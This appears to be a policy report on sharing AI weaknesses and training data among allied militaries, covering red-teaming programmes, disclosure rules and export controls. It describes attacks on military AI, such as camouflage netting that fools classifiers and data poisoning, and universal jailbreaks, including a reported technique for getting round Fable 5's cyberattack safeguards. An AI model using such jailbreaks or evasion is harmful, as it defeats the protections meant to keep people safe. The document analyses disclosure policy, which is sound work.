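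DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is much more closed. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack the AI in self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the US military could deploy within a few years. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the team is needed because the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Most earlier attacks were demonstrated in laboratories, where the attackers had unusual control over the data and the model. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the team will start with the ground vehicles. It will attack sensors, data links and other parts of the system as well as the model.

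The exercises will give attackers different amounts of knowledge, from full access to almost none. The results could show how much a leak helps an attacker in the field, which is what allies most need to know when deciding about disclosure, but allies may never see them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the classification as Secret and says that the exercises require a security clearance and that researchers need approval before they publish. It mentions no role for allied governments. The programme will give feedback to the teams defending the vehicles, but strengthening those defences is outside its scope.

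SABER has not published any results, and the work will continue for some time. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the defence company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract.

NATO's research is partly public. The Fraunhofer camouflage study appeared at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026, organised by a panel of NATO's science and technology organisation. It describes the technique as useful both for hiding people and for testing allied detectors, and its code is available to everyone, including opponents. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist also took part in Kunertova's study of how adversaries might counter allied AI, but that study tested no defences.

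In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI capable of overwhelming government and business defences was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). The warning concerned cyberattacks that people carry out with AI, not attacks on military AI. Neither the Five Eyes nor AUKUS appears to have published a test of defences for the models that their forces use.

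## Whom should a government tell about a weakness in an AI system?

Testers who attack their own government's AI will sometimes find a weakness that allied systems share. Telling the allies would let them protect themselves, but the details could leak from any government that holds them. American and British officials already have written rules for making this choice about ordinary software. The rules work best when someone can identify a flaw precisely and repair it, and both are often difficult with an AI model.

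### How a weakness in a model differs from a software bug

A typical software bug is a mistake in a few lines of code. The right input sets it off reliably, and a programmer can usually correct it without disturbing the rest of the program. A model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from its training data. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to make image classifiers harder to fool. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the same kind of attack still worked more than half the time.

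Some repairs create new problems. For example, a defence against patterns that hide tanks may make it easier to trick the model into seeing tanks that aren't there. Other repairs cost too much. OpenAI once left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Many weaknesses also show up only some of the time. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in 50. A tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. An ally would need about 150 failed attempts in a row to be 95% sure that the jailbreak works on its own model less than one time in 50. Red Hat, a software company, cites this need for statistical evidence as one reason ordinary disclosure procedures fit AI models poorly.

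A single weakness can affect several developers' models, as some jailbreaks do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Research by one of them used combinations of simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of these in two of the four leading models tested. But a weakness in one model may not affect a modified version of it. If Denmark has fine-tuned an American model on its own images, for example, a pattern that fools the original may not fool the Danish version.

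Some weaknesses are easier to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Developers can patch flaws in the software around a model, such as the program that opens image files, the same way they patch other software bugs.

### What this does to embargoes and catalogues

When researchers find a software bug, they usually tell the vendor privately and keep quiet for a few months, a period called an embargo, while it prepares a patch. An embargo suits a flaw that one vendor can fix and that nobody else is likely to find in the meantime. When a jailbreak affects five companies, all five have to keep it secret, and if none can fully fix it, the embargo has no obvious end date.

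AI tools also make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a May 2026 discussion on a mailing list for open-source security, one contributor pointed out that a criminal may run the same tool and start exploiting the flaw while the person who found it first is still observing the embargo. The discussion was about ordinary software, but the argument also applies to weaknesses in AI that a machine can search for.

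Governments cannot count on researchers to tell them about jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting them. Both companies' programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, which can stop a researcher from ever telling a government or another affected company. Anthropic set up a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, after a report of such a jailbreak led the US government to restrict its Fable 5 model in June 2026. Other developers may not follow up on reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that its model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

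Security teams normally look up published flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which numbers each flaw and links it to particular products, so a team can check whether it runs an affected version. Checking the version is much less useful when each ally has fine-tuned a model differently, since an ally may have to run the attack to find out whether it works. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue run by an American non-profit research organisation, lists techniques for attacking AI. An engineer can use it to decide what to test for, but it doesn't show whether a given model would fail.

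*FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 reporting systems and found that researchers often do not know where to report an AI flaw and that recipients rarely pass reports on. Its team built an open-source tool that sends reports to the organisations that need them, including CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. The centre can issue CVE numbers for AI flaws and alert all the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But the CVE catalogue is already under strain, and the CVE Program (2026) heard at a forum in July that AI-assisted discovery was adding work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning numbers.

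CVE and ATLAS are both public, so governments should not use either to record that a secret targeting model misses vehicles under a certain type of netting. Allies would need a classified catalogue for that, and there is no public sign of one.

### How American and British officials decide

An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in common software can tell the vendor or keep the flaw for spying. Officials decide through an equities process, in which they weigh the competing interests, or equities.

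The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the American rules, which favour disclosure unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using the flaw. Several agencies take part, and the NSA provides the secretariat. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the process led to 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of them after officials reconsidered a case from an earlier year. It gives no figure for flaws kept secret, and states that the intelligence agencies do not collect data on how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched.

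In Britain, a panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. Two bodies sit above the panel, an oversight committee and a board that can include other departments. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, normally has the final say. Tech Monitor reports that officials consider how much intelligence the flaw could yield, how likely others are to find it, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch. They review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. An outside commissioner has had a legal duty to oversee the process since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

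Both processes take allies' interests into account. British officials must consider the harm that an unrepaired flaw could do to "the UK and its allies" and whether disclosure would affect partners' operations. The American charter allows compromises between full disclosure and secrecy, including telling allied governments about a flaw on a classified basis.

But telling an ally about a flaw does not necessarily protect the ally's citizens. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* (2018) reports that each country exempts flaws shared by the other from its disclosure process. If the NSA tells GCHQ about a flaw, GCHQ will not consider disclosing it to the vendor. This makes the NSA more willing to share, but British companies could remain exposed to a flaw that their own government knows about. The American rule was once different. The U.S. government's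 *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), a policy dating from 2010, covered flaws that foreign allies had disclosed to Washington, although its classification barred those allies from reading it.

A government that keeps a weakness secret can also harm allies that had no part in the decision. Hackers stole an NSA tool called EternalBlue, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. If a stolen attack worked against an AI model, there might be no complete patch.

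Neither country's published rules mention AI models. The American charter applies to "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include them, but it excludes the misuse of a product's available features and products that have no security by design. An official could argue that a jailbreak only misuses a chatbot's available features. Britain has a similar exemption for software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in it achieves little. Lohn and Hoffman warn that the same reasoning could leave many AI users unaware of their risks. Nearly every image classifier can be fooled, so officials could use the exemption to avoid disclosing any weakness in one.

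Both processes also assume there is a vendor to tell. If British analysts learned how to fool a Chinese targeting model, they would be very unlikely to warn its makers. But attacks often transfer between models, so the same trick might work on a Danish or American one. No public rule requires the analysts to check whether it does, or to tell the ally if so.

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the American process has to change because AI is about to uncover a huge number of new flaws. Agencies might find far more than they can weigh one by one, and a flaw that rivals can find with similar tools is less valuable as a secret. The agencies may also learn more about AI models themselves. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in assessing new models. They would then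 look for weaknesses in products that allies use, and would also have an interest in exploiting some of those weaknesses.

### How much should an ally be told?

A government can tell an ally about a weakness without telling it everything. Take a netting pattern that hides launchers from a classifier:

| What the ally receives | What the ally can do | What an opponent gains from a leak |
|---|---|---|
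| A bare warning not to rely on the classifier alone | Have analysts check more of its results | The knowledge that some weakness exists |
| The class of weakness: printed patterns on netting | Add a radar and test its own models for similar failures | A good idea of where to look |
| Test cases: photographs of launchers that the classifier missed | Measure how often its own model fails and whether a repair works | Examples of the pattern to copy |
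| Full reproduction details: the pattern and the program that computed it | Generate new patterns and train against them | Working camouflage, and the means to update it after a repair |

Lohn and Hoffman favour providing working attacks more often than is usual for software. They reason that an ally may need a working attack to tell whether its own model is vulnerable, and that attacks on AI tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. RAND's test with a real Jeep supports the second point.

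The case for publishing full details is much weaker for jailbreaks, because anyone who obtains the prompt can paste it into the same chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe the method in general terms after a fix. They would also add exceptions to confidentiality agreements so that researchers could tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak.

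The government that found the weakness could also run the attack on the ally's model and report only the failure rate. The attack stays secret, but the ally has to give the other government access to its model.

### When is one more recipient worth the risk?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a leak would do 100 units of harm, through lost intelligence and equipment that opponents could now fool, and that each ally told adds a 2% chance of a leak. Telling the first ally then does 2% × 100 = 2 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing only if the improvement in the ally's protection is worth more than 2 units.

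Telling all 31 of America's NATO allies would create a 47% chance of at least one leak, by the same formula as for breaches of training data. The expected loss is about 47, or 1.5 per ally. That is less than 2 each because an opponent who has got the secret from one ally gains nothing by stealing it from another.

The answer changes when some allies are less secure than others. Suppose full details are worth 5 to each ally, knowing only the class of weakness is worth 2, and a leak of the class alone would cause a loss of only 10.

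| Ally | Chance of a leak | Net gain from full details | Net gain from the class alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | 1% | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Average | 2% | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| Poorly protected | 10% | 5 − 10 = −5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The first two allies should get full details and the third only the class of weakness. If the third ally cut its risk to 3% by improving its security, giving it full details would become the better choice, with a net gain of 2 compared with 1.7 for the class alone. Full details would also be the better choice if its security stayed poor but its drones protected the whole coalition's flank, raising the value of full details to 15 and the net gain to 5.

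The chance that an opponent finds the weakness without a leak also matters. If that chance is 50%, a leak does extra harm only half the time, so the expected harm from telling an average ally falls from 2 to 1. Protecting the ally is probably also more valuable, since an attack is more likely.

With an ordinary bug, a cautious government can tell its best-protected allies first and the others once the bug is patched, when a leak would do little harm. It has less reason to wait with an AI weakness, because the repair may be only partial. If the best available repair only halves the harm from a leak, to 50, giving full details to the poorly protected ally still adds an expected harm of 5, which cancels out the gain.

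Officials would have to guess most of these numbers. They might also undercount the benefit of sharing, because the ally gets most of the protection while the government that found the weakness suffers much of the harm from a leak.

### What passes through the existing channels

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the name change and Britain's new role as coordinator. According to UK AISI (2026), the members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,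 Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network mainly exchanges knowledge of how to test. NIST's account of the first joint exercise, in November 2024, presents lessons about method rather than the model's results. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers subjects including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The United States does not appear in UK AISI's list of participants. Shared methods would help allies compare reports of a weakness that appears only sometimes, but no public evidence suggests that the network circulates details of unrepaired weaknesses.

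Five Eyes advisories mostly cover flaws that are already known. ADS's *UK and allies warn of cyber attack vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the five countries published a list of the 15 flaws attackers had exploited most often in 2023. Attackers had first used most of them before a fix was widely available, so the list came too late for the earliest victims. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in July American and British agencies also joined Dutch and Japanese ones in issuing guidance on how vendors should work with outside researchers. That month the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of flaws found with AI. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to patch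 first.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations a tool for finding flaws instead of a list of them. In April 2026, Anthropic began the project by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The model had found a 27-year-old bug in widely used open-source code. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the project in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that each organisation had to meet security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan among those countries.

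The project looks for flaws in ordinary software, so it could help secure the programs around a military model but would not reveal that netting fools the model itself. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes the project as an attempt to build a private-sector equities process. Allied governments have limited control over that process. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in July that the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos, and that the US Commerce Department could withdraw access when it saw fit.

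The broadest promise to share warnings is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control over AI. They will also put the non-sensitive results of model tests in a public repository and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but The Next Web reported that the United States did not sign.

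Allies would learn from alerts about serious incidents that something had gone wrong, but perhaps not how to reproduce it. Test results that reveal a usable weakness would probably count as sensitive. The published summaries cover companies' most advanced models and do not mention failures in military systems.

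## When does sharing data or a model with an ally count as an export?

Even after a government decides that an ally should have a dataset, a defended model or the details of a weakness, whoever hands it over may first need an export licence. American law matters most, partly because so much military AI comes from the United States and partly because American restrictions still apply to an item after it leaves the country.

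### Two sets of American rules

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles, such as missiles and military infrared cameras, and related information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

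ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data". The current definition, in *Technical data* on eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, covers information, including photographs, needed to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article. It also covers classified information about defence articles and software directly related to them. It excludes general scientific principles, information in the public domain and basic descriptions of what a weapon does.

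The definition does not mention training data. A factory hardly needs a drone's picture of a tank to build the drone's camera, although it might need the calibration records stored with the picture. But a developer does need labelled pictures to build a classifier. If the classifier is itself a defence article, perhaps because it guides a missile, the pictures start to look like technical data. The same reasoning gives rough answers for the other things allies might share:

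| What the ally receives | Under ITAR | Under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sensor images | Technical data if someone requires them to develop or test a defence article, or if they are classified and relate to one | Controlled only if someone requires them to develop, make or use a listed item |
| Model weights | Probably controlled if the model is part of a weapon | No entry of their own since November 2026, but BIS can still demand a licence by letter |
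| Test results | Technical data if someone requires them to operate, test or modify a defence article | Controlled only if someone requires them to develop, make or use a listed item |
| Engineering help | A "defence service", even if no data changes hands | Mostly controlled only when technology changes hands |

An American company may need US government permission to give an ally engineering help, even if it sends no American data. The State Department's final rule on AUKUS trade (2025) discusses a company that advises Australia's defence department on certain classified intelligence electronics and uses only Australian information to do so. The company may still need permission because the State Department wants a say in how other countries use American know-how.

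An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under ITAR, an engineer in Texas who shows technical data to a Danish colleague has made a deemed export to Denmark. The EAR have a similar rule for technology and source code. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under either set of rules. For someone with more than one past or present citizenship, the release is an export to all of those countries under ITAR, but only to the country of their most recent citizenship under the EAR.

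American export restrictions still apply after data leaves the United States. ITAR defines a retransfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country, such as when a British ministry gives American data to a British company. Sending that data from Britain to Australia is a reexport. Either may need American permission, even if no American takes part.

### The AUKUS exemption

In August 2024, the State Department published an exemption that lets Australia, Britain and the United States trade many defence articles without licences. It took effect that September. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* gives the present conditions:

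- The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Both sides must be eligible. National government departments are, and so are American companies that have registered with the State Department. British and Australian companies must become authorised users, which involves a check by their own government.
- The item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.
- Its value must stay below the level at which the State Department has to notify Congress, and the deal must not involve making major weapons abroad.

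The value limit is harder to apply to a dataset than to a radar, because a dataset may have no market price. Officials tell companies to calculate the value shipment by shipment.

The exclusion list includes much missile technology, some anti-tamper features, and classified electronics for gathering intelligence. Unclassified vehicle images would probably not be excluded, but classified recordings from an intelligence sensor might be. Britain and Australia keep their own lists, and the State Department says the three will never match perfectly, so a dataset could need a licence in one direction but not the other.

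By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries and estimated that the exclusion list would have kept about 18% of them out of the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is about 40% of the six weeks a drone design typically lasts in Ukraine. There are no separate figures for AI, and neither the 700 nor the 18% measures how much data now moves without a licence.

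The US Commerce Department made a parallel change, removing the licence requirement for a range of dual-use technologies going to Britain or Australia, according to vLex's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade*.

Companies asked the State Department to go further. One suggested a general licence for passing unclassified items on to NATO and Five Eyes partners in support of AUKUS, and others wanted to include Canada, which has an older exemption with different terms. Officials refused, saying that Congress had written the law for three countries. They added a narrower exemption for items that the three countries' forces, or contractors working alongside them, need on operations elsewhere.

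### Following one image set

Suppose an American company has 50,000 unclassified infrared images of vehicles, recorded by the military drone camera it makes and labelled by its analysts. It wants to share them with the British defence ministry.

1. **The company sends the images to the ministry.** If the images are technical data, this is an export. The company can use the AUKUS exemption, because the ministry is eligible and the images are probably not on the exclusion list. It is unclear whether they are technical data at all. The company can ask the State Department for a ruling, but a cautious one will simply treat them as controlled.

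2. **The ministry passes them to a contractor in Bristol.** This is a retransfer. It needs no licence if the contractor is an authorised user, and American permission if not. The situation is harder if the company originally used an ordinary licence. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, nobody may use a technical-data licence for foreign production or technical assistance without the State Department's approval. A licence that lets British analysts study the images might therefore not let a contractor build a product from them. Whether training a model counts as production is unsettled.

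3. **The contractor shows them to an engineer who is both British and French.** ITAR treats this as a release to France too. A separate exemption lets approved recipients give material to employees with a second nationality, if the employer meets its screening conditions. If the images were classified, the engineer would need a security clearance equivalent to the American Secret level. Either way, the contractor has to know its employees' nationalities.

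4. **The contractor trains a model and sends the weights to Australia's defence department.** Britain may require a licence for this under its own law. The United States has a say only if the model carries the restrictions on the images, and even then the AUKUS exemption would normally cover the transfer.

Inside AUKUS, then, the uncertainty about the model costs little. It becomes important if Australia wants to give the model to Canada or Estonia.

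### Does a model carry its data's restrictions?

Under the State Department's rule, a defence article produced from technical data sent under the exemption stays under American control, so passing it to a fourth country needs American permission. The rule may cover the Bristol contractor's model, which was produced from the images in the ordinary sense of "produced". Stony Brook University's staff guide, *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, explains that under ITAR a larger article becomes controlled when it incorporates a controlled one. Since attackers can sometimes extract information about training images from a model, an official could argue that the model incorporates the images.

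There are good arguments that a model does not inherit the export controls on its training images. A file of weights does not contain the 50,000 pictures it was trained on in the way that a missile contains its gyroscope. The State Department's wording also applies only if the product is a defence article. A model that guides a weapon probably is one, but a model that counts lorries at a supply depot may not be, even if both were trained on the same images. Neither department appears to have published a ruling on a trained model.

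Mixed datasets make the problem worse. Under the EAR, a foreign product is usually free of American control if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. ITAR has no such threshold. If allies train a model on 100,000 pooled frames of equal value, and 1,000 of them are American technical data, the American share is 1%, well under the EAR limit. Under ITAR, that 1% could still give the American government a veto over where the model goes.

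The EAR can also apply to products with no American parts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a penalty of about $36 million that BIS imposed on the German company Bosch in June 2026. Two Bosch subsidiaries had made sensors and car software in Germany for the Chinese company Huawei. They needed American licences because important equipment in their plants was made using American technology. That rule applies to particular buyers, so it wouldn't cover most models that allies train for themselves.

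Methods that keep the images in their home country may still involve an export. ITAR doesn't treat sending unclassified technical data abroad as an export if the data is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and only authorised people can decrypt it. In federated learning, however, the server has to use the model updates it receives. If someone could reconstruct an image from an update, a lawyer could argue that sending the update disclosed the image.

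A partner that is refused permission to share the model with a third country cannot remove the influence of the American images from the trained weights. It would have to retrain the model without them, so it is much easier to agree which third countries may have the model before training starts.

### British, Australian and European controls

Similar rules apply when allies send data to American agencies. Britain's Export Control Order of 2008 requires a licence to send listed military technology abroad, including by email or by giving someone remote access. In 2024 Britain issued an open general licence for AUKUS that approved exporters can use without applying each time. A British ministry that wanted to send the same technology to Poland would need a different licence.

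Australia had to tighten its law to get the exemption, because Congress required Australia and Britain to have controls comparable to America's. Amendments to Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act, in force since September 2024, removed most permit requirements for Britain and the United States. They also created offences that resemble the American rules on deemed exports and reexports. An Australian researcher may now need a permit to show controlled data to a foreign colleague in Melbourne, unless the colleague comes from one of about 25 approved countries or another exception applies.

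A 2021 European Union regulation controls dual-use exports, including electronic transfers. A general authorisation lets companies send most listed items to close partners, including Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Member states still control military exports themselves, although they have agreed common criteria. Sending a French targeting dataset to Britain therefore requires French approval, and France can set conditions on passing it on.

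Such conditions can cause disputes between allies. For several years Germany held up a British plan to sell more Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia because the aircraft contains German parts. It dropped its objection in January 2024. Germany could have a similar veto over a model trained partly on German images if the agreement to share them included one.

### From controlling weights to controlling access

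The United States first tried to control model weights themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the new rule required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies and partners could receive the weights without a licence, but Poland and several other NATO members were not among them.

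The threshold was far too high to catch a typical drone detector. Suppose a detector needs 100 billion operations to process one frame, and three times as many to learn from it. Training on Ukraine's five million frames, with 100 passes through the data, would take

3 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^6 × 100 = 1.5 × 10^20 operations

The January rule's threshold was more than 600,000 times higher, and ITAR matters much more for a model that far below it. The rule was aimed at large general models that might help a headquarters plan operations or find software flaws.

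The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the January rule and stop enforcing it in the meantime. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was also a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the January rule was still legally in force, so exporters of model weights had to decide how far to rely on the administration's promise not to enforce it.

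### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The US government had already seen the model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

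Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which covered "any destination worldwide" and deemed exports. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order applied to allied governments as much as to rivals, and to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

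Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. The AUKUS exemption did not help British or Australian users because it applies to ITAR, and Lutnick had acted under the EAR.

Accounts of what prompted the order differ, but all start with Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to take the warning seriously.

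Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate an attack. The company tested weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

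*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. It also cites a single-source report linking the order to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says officials never raised this. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, according to Fortune (2026). There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the order.

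On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

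He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it interrupts harmless programming work more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

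### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also let BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

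Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the model's reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for that fear, but they raise several doubts:

- The EAR control technology that someone requires to develop, make or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. Earlier controls covered a model's weights or source code, not the model as such.
- Users of Mythos and Fable have only query access and never receive the weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
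- The provision on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 act requires, and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the government's powers.

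Commerce has since issued a rule on remote access to chips, but not to models, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also formally repeals the January 2025 rule and removes the entry for model weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say renting out computing power was outside its authority. Since the US government has dropped that position, it may also drop its old view of remote access to software.

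The November rule directly affects some of America's partners. Singapore is one of five countries that now need licences for advanced chips, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the risk of diversion as the reason.

So the United States has no general rule on exporting model weights or on foreign access to a model, but Commerce could send another letter like the one in June. It may not need to, since OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request.

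### Diversion to rivals and the cost to allies

There is a real risk that data or a model shared with an ally will be diverted to someone else. According to Miller & Chevalier, the American company Cadence sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that was using another name. Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. A front company could deceive a contractor in an allied country in the same way. Copied data cannot be recalled, so a government that waits for proof of diversion may act too late.

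Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding which models to control. Officials can restrict only models that give an opponent something it could not get elsewhere, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability. The second approach is easier to administer because officials do not have to know what every other model can do. But it also restricts allies' access to things that rivals already have.

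If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order denied rivals little, because a Chinese model could already do what alarmed the officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Commerce has not published its own evaluation. The order would look more reasonable if a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Even then, Commerce could have exempted allied agencies from the start. It exempted named American organisations two weeks later, which shows that such exemptions were possible. Axios reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and some European politicians called Washington's power to cut them off a "kill switch".

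The case for controlling raw military recordings is stronger under the same test. A rival cannot easily get 50,000 images from an American infrared camera elsewhere, and having them could help the rival learn what the camera can see. Labels for commercial satellite pictures reveal much less about American equipment, so requiring a licence to share them with an ally protects little, and the licence still takes weeks.

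The order also gives allies a reason to want a model's weights rather than just query access. Foreign users who depended on Anthropic's servers lost both models the day the letter arrived, whereas an ally running copies on its own computers could have kept using them. For the same reason, Washington may be less willing to share the weights.

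## How do classification and ownership rules limit what an ally may receive?

An export licence lets a company send controlled data abroad. If the data is classified, the government must also decide that the ally may have it. A contractor may also hold rights in the data that the government can't give away. Suppose Norway wants to train a detector on 60,000 infrared frames of Russian vehicles that an American surveillance drone recorded and army analysts labelled.

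### From the drone to a Norwegian server

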